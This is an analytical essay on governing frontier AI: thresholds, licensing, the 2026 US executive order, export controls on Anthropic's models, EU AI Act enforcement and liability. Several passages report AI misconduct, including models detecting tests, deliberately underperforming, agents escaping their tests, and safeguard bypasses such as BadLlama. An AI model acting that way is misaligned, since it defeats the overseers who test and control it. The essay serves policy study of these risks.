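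Compute is still useful. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it should be used as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not as the only basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs. That seems right. Compute is an easy filter to apply, and some mistakes are tolerable if a developer caught by accident only has to fill in a form, but it's a bad basis for banning anything.

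### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would make the company the main target. Their illustrative rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. (Dean Ball has since worked for the White House. He now works for OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report he advised on.)

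Their first argument is that the list of companies at the frontier changes much more slowly than the list of models, and legislators can follow it without technical training. A company rule also avoids having to define a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. Officials could instead require a covered company to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found in any of its systems.

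The second argument is that some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from the properties of its models. A company might let a rival state steal the secret of a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. The Hugging Face break-in supports their argument because it happened while OpenAI was running an evaluation, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late.

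A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold. The paper argues that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. California's affiliate rule similarly counts the revenue of related companies together.

The more serious objection is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a rule for the biggest spenders will miss many of the people who could cause harm. AISI's tests suggest that some open-weight models already catch up with closed ones in hacking within months. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer, though they recommend heavy investment in defences and argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

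The choice of financial measure also affects which companies a rule covers. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A company like that could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and avoid most of California's duties because it had too little revenue, but a test based on research spending would cover it. California's test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 has no large-developer duties until January 2028. Brookings reports a more general worry that thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", where a company that barely crosses the line suddenly takes on a set of new duties.

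California's combination of compute and revenue thresholds is a reasonable compromise for now. It excludes most start-ups, and it excludes Airbnb unless officials count Alibaba's training as Airbnb's own. But a developer that falls below either threshold escapes most duties. A legislature more worried about gaps than about burden could cover developers that meet either threshold.

### Capability triggers and the secret benchmark

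The US government's voluntary scheme for early access to new models uses a different trigger, which combines a capability test with official designation. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials.

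The order's test for hacking ability has a clear advantage over a compute threshold, because a model qualifies by how well it hacks, regardless of its size. In June, R&D World reported that cheap open-weight models and small specialised ones fell below the trigger. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told the magazine that small models would be covered if they learned to find security flaws independently. But the order tests only for hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that basis.

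Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that capability triggers generally give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one brings new duties. Government testing reduces that problem, but a developer can still decline to submit its model if the scheme is voluntary. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

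In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical details of the benchmark should stay classified, but says a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will want to review the model. She points to export controls, for which the US government published simple limits for decades, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She proposes a public screen based on compute or capability, with the classified tests as a second stage.

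The case for publishing some kind of screen is strong, because developers can't plan around a secret screen and Congress can't judge whether officials apply it consistently. Publishing it would let developers aim just below it, and a detailed capability list might show adversaries what American officials fear most. A compute figure would reveal very little, though, and officials could keep the power to designate a model that fell below it. A public hacking test would match the danger more closely than a compute figure, provided officials fixed the token limit so that developers couldn't lower their scores by giving the model fewer tokens.

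### Keeping the boundary current

Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, work with industry on a capability-based definition and update it regularly, so that it continues to cover only the few models that warrant exceptional rules. This works for studying the newest and least understood models, but less well for dangers that officials already understand. A model that can help someone make a weapon in 2026 will be just as helpful in 2028, even if dozens of better models have overtaken it by then. A government with both aims needs a regularly updated definition for studying new models and a fixed capability threshold for known dangers.

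Someone also needs the authority to change which developers and models a rule covers. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, once a year, and legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let the Attorney General make them by regulation. At the pace of early 2026, one leading developer would release about seven frontier models between reviews. The department's first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature would then have to pass a bill, so a new definition probably won't take effect before 2028.

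## Licensing, approval before release and powers to stop

Licensing is the most demanding requirement for AI developers. It forbids a company to train or release a model covered by the law without official permission. Governments already require such permission for new medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors.

### How a licence would work

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at hacking. The developer would apply to a regulator, describing the model, its training compute, its intended customers and whether they could download it. The regulator would check whether the law covers the model.

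The developer would also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out several forms the argument can take in *Safety Cases* (2024). The simplest is that the model could not cause a disaster even if someone tried to make it do so. A developer whose model clearly could must instead argue that its safeguards will hold, which is harder to show because testers keep finding ways around safeguards.

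Outside evaluators would then repeat the most important tests and try to break the safeguards. An official would compare the remaining risk with a limit set in law, then approve the release, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. The conditions might require the developer to sell only to vetted customers at first, watch for misuse, and apply again after a major update. If new evidence showed the model was more dangerous than the tests had suggested, the regulator could suspend or withdraw the licence.

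Under a licensing system, a developer must wait for an official to approve a model before releasing it, whereas a power to stop lets the developer go ahead unless an official objects. When the regulator has too few staff, licensing delays safe models, while a stop power alone lets dangerous ones through.

### The 2023 proposals

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could take licences away from companies that broke safety standards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both and asked senators to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

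Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues developed the idea further in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They gave three reasons why ordinary product rules might not be enough: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials could see what companies were building, and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option. They acknowledged that licensing could slow innovation or leave the regulator serving the companies it oversees. Anderljung's co-authors included Jade Leung, now at AISI, and Tim Fist, who later co-wrote the low-regret recommendations.

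That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, but Congress never enacted it. Altman later changed his mind, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. OpenAI has since partly returned to its earlier position. According to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, it now supports mandatory independent assessments and rules for when AI development should slow down or stop.

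### How many safe models a test would hold up

A licence can be no better than the test behind it. In an invented example, developers submit 40 models in a year, and two of them are dangerous. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average:

- dangerous models caught: 2 × 0.80 = 1.6
- dangerous models missed: 2 × 0.20 = 0.4
- safe models held: 38 × 0.10 = 3.8
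- share of holds that are justified: 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 3.8) ≈ 30%

So about seven in ten holds are mistakes, even though the test sounds accurate. Companies would have some reason to complain, but the test can still be useful. The regulator holds 3.8 safe models for every 1.6 dangerous ones it stops, or about 2.4 needless holds per dangerous model stopped. If a dangerous release does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a needless hold, the scheme is worth having, leaving aside the cost of the tests.

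The result depends heavily on which models the law covers. If a badly drawn definition brings in another 160 harmless models, the regulator holds 19.8 safe models on average and only 7.5% of holds are justified. The result also depends on models behaving normally during the test. If dangerous models can detect the test and the catch rate falls to 40%, the regulator officially approves an average of 1.2 of the two dangerous models.

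A slower second test of the flagged models could clear most of the safe ones. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, only 0.38 safe models are still on hold, and 77% of the remaining holds are justified. But the second test also clears some dangerous models by mistake, so the number missed rises from 0.4 to 0.72. No combination of tests removes this trade-off, so a regulator also needs the power to withdraw a model it has approved.

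### The voluntary American scheme

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after declining to sign an earlier version on 21 May, PBS News reported. According to the Miami Herald, the administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. The final order gives the government up to 30 days' access to a model, down from 90 in the earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

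A developer first asks officials whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model" under the National Security Agency's classified hacking tests. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The developer can also work with the agencies to choose those partners, Roll Call (2026) reported. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so officials may see it well over a month before the public does.

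No official approves or refuses a release in this process. The developer can ignore the testers' findings or stay out of the scheme altogether. The law firm Skadden nevertheless told clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the scheme could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Ten days after the signing, the government stopped two models by another legal route.

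### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including those it employed. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, probably because it could not reliably tell which were foreign nationals.

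The government acted after a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, said it had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. That may be true, but it only partly answers the concern, because a bypass matters more when the underlying model is better at hacking. Outsiders can't judge how much better Fable was because no test results have been published.

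On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after they began. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives the terms of his letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models.

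For those 18 days, the United States had something close to a licence for two models. The arrangement included a decision, conditions and a withdrawal, but no published safety standard for Anthropic to meet. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI complied. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers". He had a point, since a company left off the list could lose business to a rival on it without learning why.

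### European and Chinese powers

The EU's AI Act does not require approval before release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the compute threshold, and must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or to its source code.

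Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. If the developer doesn't comply, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also hold a structured dialogue with the developer first and make the developer's commitments binding.

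China comes closer to a licence. Since August 2023, many companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities, and in practice the filing works much like an approval. The system shows that a large country can screen AI services before they launch without halting its industry. But the assessment concentrates on the content a service might produce, including politically forbidden content, so it is poor evidence that officials can recognise a model that is dangerously good at hacking.

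### What the Commons committee wants

Byrne's committee found that Britain had none of these powers. In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps:

1. No definition of which harms and risks are unacceptable.
2. No legal power to get access to models.
3. No independent check of developers' safety claims.
4. Too little control over training, containment and use inside the company before release.
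5. No required evidence of safety before release.
6. No duty to report incidents.
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. Inadequate rules on liability and compensation.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee wants the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law, it also recommends a new regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

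Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This division of labour is sensible because developers may share less with AISI if it can also shut them down, and testers who had approved a model might be slow to admit they were wrong. The United States separates its air crash investigators from its aviation regulator for a similar reason. However, the new regulator would have to compete with AISI and the companies for scarce experts, or depend on AISI to understand its cases.

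The first gap matters most, because a regulator can't decide whether a model is too dangerous until someone sets the acceptable level of risk. Elected ministers should, in principle, make that choice, but leaving it to them means the hardest part of the proposed law is still unwritten.

The table compares what each scheme has at each stage of a licence.

| Stage | US voluntary scheme | EU AI Act | Commons committee's proposal |
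|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Developer may ask whether its model is covered | Developer must notify the Commission | Law would designate high-risk systems |
| Safety evidence | None required | Developer must assess and document risks | Developer must support its safety claims |
| Outside test | Government access for up to 30 days | Commission may evaluate the model | Independent evaluators get access |
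| Decision | None | No approval needed | Regulator could delay or prohibit deployment |
| Conditions | Developer and agencies may choose early partners | Commission can ask for risks to be reduced | Restrictions, and reassessment after material changes |
| Withdrawal | None in the order, but officials have used export controls | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | Regulator could suspend services |

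The Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar view in September. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee says British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of one that poses unacceptable risks. It proposes a body that could do both, across every sector of the economy. In *AI & Human Rights*, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), of the law firm Brabners, doubt that one regulator could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. Their doubt applies less to Byrne's plan, which concentrates on high-risk systems.

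Some parliamentarians would rather ban the most dangerous systems than license them. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a private member's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers AI able to seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. Testing for that ability safely would be very hard, so the bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources someone could use to build such a system. Officials would still have to decide which precursors to allow, much as they would under licensing.

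The government has not accepted a stop power. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that it recently rejected an emergency "kill switch". On 30 November, Burnham set out four guardrails, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) lists as human control, transparency, independent assessment and public benefit. Introducing the transcript of their exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) wrote that Burnham had picked up many of his committee's principles. Burnham did pick up many of them, but human control includes being able to "intervene", and he didn't commit to letting a regulator intervene against a company's wishes.

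### Objections to licensing

Critics doubt that officials can define a licensed AI product because, as Ludlam and her colleagues point out, developers keep updating it after release. If every update needed a licence, developers would put off security fixes. The committee's answer is to reassess only material changes. Aviation regulators do roughly the same when they approve a type of aircraft and then review major modifications. But engineers know fairly well which changes to an aircraft affect its safety, while AI developers are sometimes surprised by the effects of a small amount of extra training.

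The risk of political abuse is harder to answer. A government that can block a model could punish a company for criticising it or help one that donated to its party. The usual protections are published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and an appeal to a court. These would make abuse easier to see, though they would not stop a determined government.

The Anthropic case happened without any licensing law, though people often cite it as a reason not to create such a power. American officials already had broad export powers with few of those protections. A narrow licensing law could therefore leave a government with less arbitrary power than it has now, if it also limited the use of export controls against domestic releases. Without that limit, the law would only give officials another way to stop a model.

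Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and might make society less safe. On the economic side, TechRadar argues that a company with billions of dollars can absorb expensive independent testing much more easily than a small rival can. If a safety case and tests cost $20 million, for example, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion and 4% at one earning $500 million.

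Limiting the law to the largest developers, as OpenAI proposes, protects start-ups only until they can compete at the frontier. They then face the full cost of licensing, just when incumbents have the most to gain from burdening them. The government could reduce this cost by paying for the tests itself or charging fees in proportion to revenue. The government would be wise to do one or the other, because the companies most willing to accept licensing are also the ones that can best afford it.

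A 30-day review postpones each model by 30 days, but if the law covers only release, the developer can build the next model in the meantime, so releases need not come further apart. A queue forms if models arrive faster than the regulator can review them. Forty such reviews a year would take one team 1,200 days, so a regulator needs at least four teams working all year to keep up. Three teams would finish about 36 and carry four over, and the wait would grow each year.

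Delaying a release also keeps the model from users, including defenders who could use it to repair their software. Staged release reduces that loss by giving some of them early access, as it did with Mythos Preview. If a model is good at hacking, the delay before full release can make that release safer, because partners have time to fix vulnerabilities. The delay helps much less if the main danger is that the model could help someone build a weapon, because partners can't fix people's physical vulnerability to weapons the way they can fix software.

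The most serious weakness of approval before release is that it can come too late, as it would have for the Hugging Face break-in. The EU's power to stop a model is similarly limited because it mainly applies to models on the market.

The committee's proposal to let a regulator pause training and testing would fill this gap, but it would be much more intrusive, since officials would need to know what was happening inside a company day by day. Requiring permission before training starts is simpler, but there is no model to test at that stage, so officials would be judging little more than a plan and a compute figure. A better time for a check is after a model has finished training and before it gets access to the company's code, its computing clusters or the internet. By then the developer has a model to test, and the model has had little chance to do harm.

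### Releases that nobody can reverse

Withdrawing a licence, the last stage of licensing, does not work for open-weight models because the developer no longer controls the copies. Licence conditions are weak for the same reason. A developer can ask users not to remove the safeguards, but *BadLlama* (2023), by Pranav Gade and colleagues, showed that safeguards could be removed from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Evaluators should test open-weight models with the safeguards removed, because some users will run them that way.

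The screening example shows why a regulator might use a stricter test for open models. Suppose a dangerous model does 10 units of harm a month. A closed model that the developer withdraws after two months does 20 units in total, while an open one that people use for three years does 360. Holding a model back needlessly does 5 units of harm in either case.

A stricter setting of the test catches 95% of dangerous models but flags 30% of safe ones. With the same 40 releases, it catches 1.9 dangerous models instead of 1.6 and holds 11.4 safe ones instead of 3.8. That is about 25 more needless holds for each additional dangerous model caught, so the stricter setting is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does more than about 25 times the harm of a needless hold. A dangerous release does four times the harm if the model is closed, so the ordinary setting is right in that case, and 72 times the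 harm if it is open, which justifies the stricter setting.

A hold on open models may do more harm than this assumes. Researchers rely on them to study how AI works, and hospitals and firms can run them without sending private data to a developer. A developer could reduce the conflict by offering a model through its own servers for several months and releasing the weights only if nothing alarming happened. That would give outsiders time to find abilities the official test missed, while the developer could still switch the model off.

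Britain could impose such a rule on British developers but would struggle to enforce it elsewhere. The Commons committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt. This objection is serious but doesn't apply to every model. When the world's most capable model is closed, a rule that keeps its developer from publishing the weights too early still gives other countries time to prepare.

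### Making developers pay for harm instead

The main alternative is liability, under which a company can release what it likes but must compensate people it harms. Officials don't have to predict which models are dangerous, and they never hold up a release needlessly. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it knows its own models better than a regulator does.

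Liability works best for harms that are fairly common and clearly traceable, such as a medical chatbot recommending the wrong dose. It works badly when the damage could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose an accident would cost £500 billion and has a 1% chance of happening, so the expected harm is £5 billion. A company worth £50 billion can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is only £0.5 billion. If a precaution that removes the risk costs £1 billion, society gains £4 billion from it on average, but the company saves money by skipping it.

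The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, though these businesses often have less money and are less able to spot the risks. A hospital that signs a developer's standard terms may have to pay for a flaw it could not have found. The Commons committee likewise wants the law to specify who is responsible along the AI supply chain, with criminal penalties for harmful misuse.

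Some claims will become easier in the EU from 9 December 2026, when member countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The directive covers only harm to individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

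Governments can use both liability and licensing, but licensing can weaken liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device before sale blocked most state-law lawsuits over its safety. An AI developer with a licence would probably ask for similar protection. A legislature that granted it would be relying almost entirely on the regulator's test, which in the example above misses a fifth of dangerous models. It would be safer to write into the law that a licence is no defence against lawsuits over a model's safety.

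Legislators could also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their safety work. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed letting courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been an enormous one. The damages would reflect the larger risk. The Hugging Face break-in did little economic damage, so OpenAI would owe little in ordinary compensation, but it might owe a great deal more under Weil's rule. The court would first have to estimate how likely a much worse outcome had been, with little more evidence than a licensing official has before a release.

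## Technical standards and codes of practice

Courts and licensing officials need a way to judge whether a developer took enough care. Legislators usually put a general duty in the law and leave the technical details to a standards body or a group of experts.

### How a standard acquires legal force

European toy law shows how a technical standard can support a legal duty. Toys must not choke children, and under the European standard EN 71, no loose part of a toy for children under three may fit inside a small cylinder of fixed size. A manufacturer that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means officials must assume the toy meets the legal duty unless they can show otherwise. Manufacturers can ignore the standard and prove safety another way, but few do.

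Only harmonised standards have this effect. The European Commission requests them, European standards bodies write them, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk (which the law presumes above a compute threshold) to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. Until a harmonised standard is available, developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, according to the text of the Act on the Future of Life Institute's website. The Act reserves the presumption of compliance for harmonised standards, although UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* tells companies that following the code should bring one. The code's own text says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

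### Who wrote the EU's code and who signed it

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The safety and security chapter took nine months to draft, according to the drafters' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The nine chairs and vice-chairs included Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models of all kinds.

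The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. On 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act, and still had not signed a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

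Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to comply with the law and show by other means that it does. The Commission says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories also join a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code.

### From identifying a risk to releasing a model

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. In the chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a process that a developer must complete before release:

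1. **Write a safety framework.** The developer must finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.
2. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others.
3. **Analyse each risk.** The developer describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".
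4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer sets measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.
5. **Proceed or hold back.** If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, and assess it again.
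6. **Report.** The AI Office gets a model report by the release date. It can allow up to 15 more business days for a developer acting in good faith that has sent an interim report.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had to test Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

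The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. That is a benefit, but the developer makes this decision and also wants to release the model.

### Turning "manage cyber risk" into a test

The code limits cyber risk to the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them possible for less skilled people. Developers still have to define their own risk tiers. METR has published a template whose sample "unacceptable" tier describes a model that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. The code does not prescribe this wording, and developers can change it.

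Suppose a developer uses a 32-step network attack like AISI's and decides that a model reaches the unacceptable tier if it can finish the attack in 10% of attempts or more. The model fails all of its first ten attempts. If a model fails *n* times out of *n*, the highest success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten failures, this gives 26%, so the test hasn't shown that the model is below the tier. The developer needs 29 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 10%, and 299 to rule out 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra used about $50 of tokens on AISI's hardest test, so 29 runs at that price would cost about $1,450, far less than building a realistic test.

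If the model reaches the tier, the developer can still release it with safeguards strong enough to make the risk acceptable. The table shows what the developer might record at each stage.

| Stage | The developer's entry | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals use the model to take over company networks | Which attackers to plan for |
| Test | 32-step attack, 29 attempts, 100 million tokens each, safeguards off | Whether a network without defenders is a fair substitute for a real one |
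| Pass level | No completed attacks | Why the limit is 10% and not 1% |
| Safeguard, if the model fails | Vetted customers only, with filters that withstand 40 hours of expert attack | Whether real attackers would spend longer |
| Record | Results, at least five random samples from each evaluation, and the reasons for release | Whether those reasons are good enough |

The 40-hour figure is as arbitrary as the 10% figure. Every system AISI had examined by December 2025 would have failed a stricter rule that nobody may ever find a way around the filters. The developer must also report the conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold, which gives officials something specific to check later.

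### Enforcement since August 2026

On 3 August, the day after the Commission's enforcement powers began, the AI Office published its account of a July taskforce meeting. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the office lets developers use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses let developers accept a danger because other models already pose it. Without the limits, one careless release could lower the safety level for everyone.

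On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. It asked developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped their tests, asking how many had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk,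 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

The companies may have a legal defence because the agents escaped during tests, and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have promised more than the law requires,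 but a voluntary promise can't extend the Commission's legal powers.

### Other kinds of standard

The EU's harmonised AI standards have taken much longer than the code. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write them by April 2025 for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the bodies missed the deadline. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators gave the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing. Companies would then have to prove compliance without the presumption of conformity that comes from following harmonised standards.

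Harmonised standards take longer partly because they have legal effect, so national standards bodies have to agree on them. A small appointed group could finish the code in nine months. For frontier AI, a quick code with less legal force is probably the better choice, since a standard that took three years would describe models no longer in use.

The United States has relied on a voluntary document. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It sorts the work into four functions:

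- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks.
- **Map:** work out where and how the system could cause harm.
- **Measure:** test and track those risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to treat first, and treat them.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sets no pass level and leaves each organisation to choose how much risk it will tolerate. A hospital and a frontier developer can therefore both use it, but a regulator can't easily say that either has failed to comply. States can still give NIST's guidance legal force. In Texas, since January 2026, a company that discovers through an internal review that it has broken the state's AI law has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI.

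The British Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that AISI would publish details of new international standards, for discussion at the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. AISI is well placed to write them because it builds and runs the tests that a standard would describe. But it can't make anyone follow a standard, and Britain has no frontier AI law that could refer to one. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain publicly how they incorporate international standards, so AISI's work could have a legal effect there before it has one in Britain.

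### Are the tests good enough?

A technical standard depends on knowing how to measure what it regulates. Toy safety standards, for example, identify choking hazards by checking whether a part fits inside a cylinder. AI models are harder to measure because they can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and their scores change with the number of tokens they use and how evaluators treat cheating. Writing such a test into a standard could make an unreliable score look official.

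The code deals with this by requiring certain testing methods instead of particular scores. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to bring out a model's abilities, give it the tools a real attacker would have, and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. These requirements are sensible, but if nobody can reliably tell whether a model is hiding an ability, the developer has to allow for that in its safety margin, and the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

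### Who decides what counts as safe?

Drafters depend on companies because companies know the most about frontier models. This gives companies influence, especially over harmonised standards. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the European committee writing the AI standards represented companies or consultancies.

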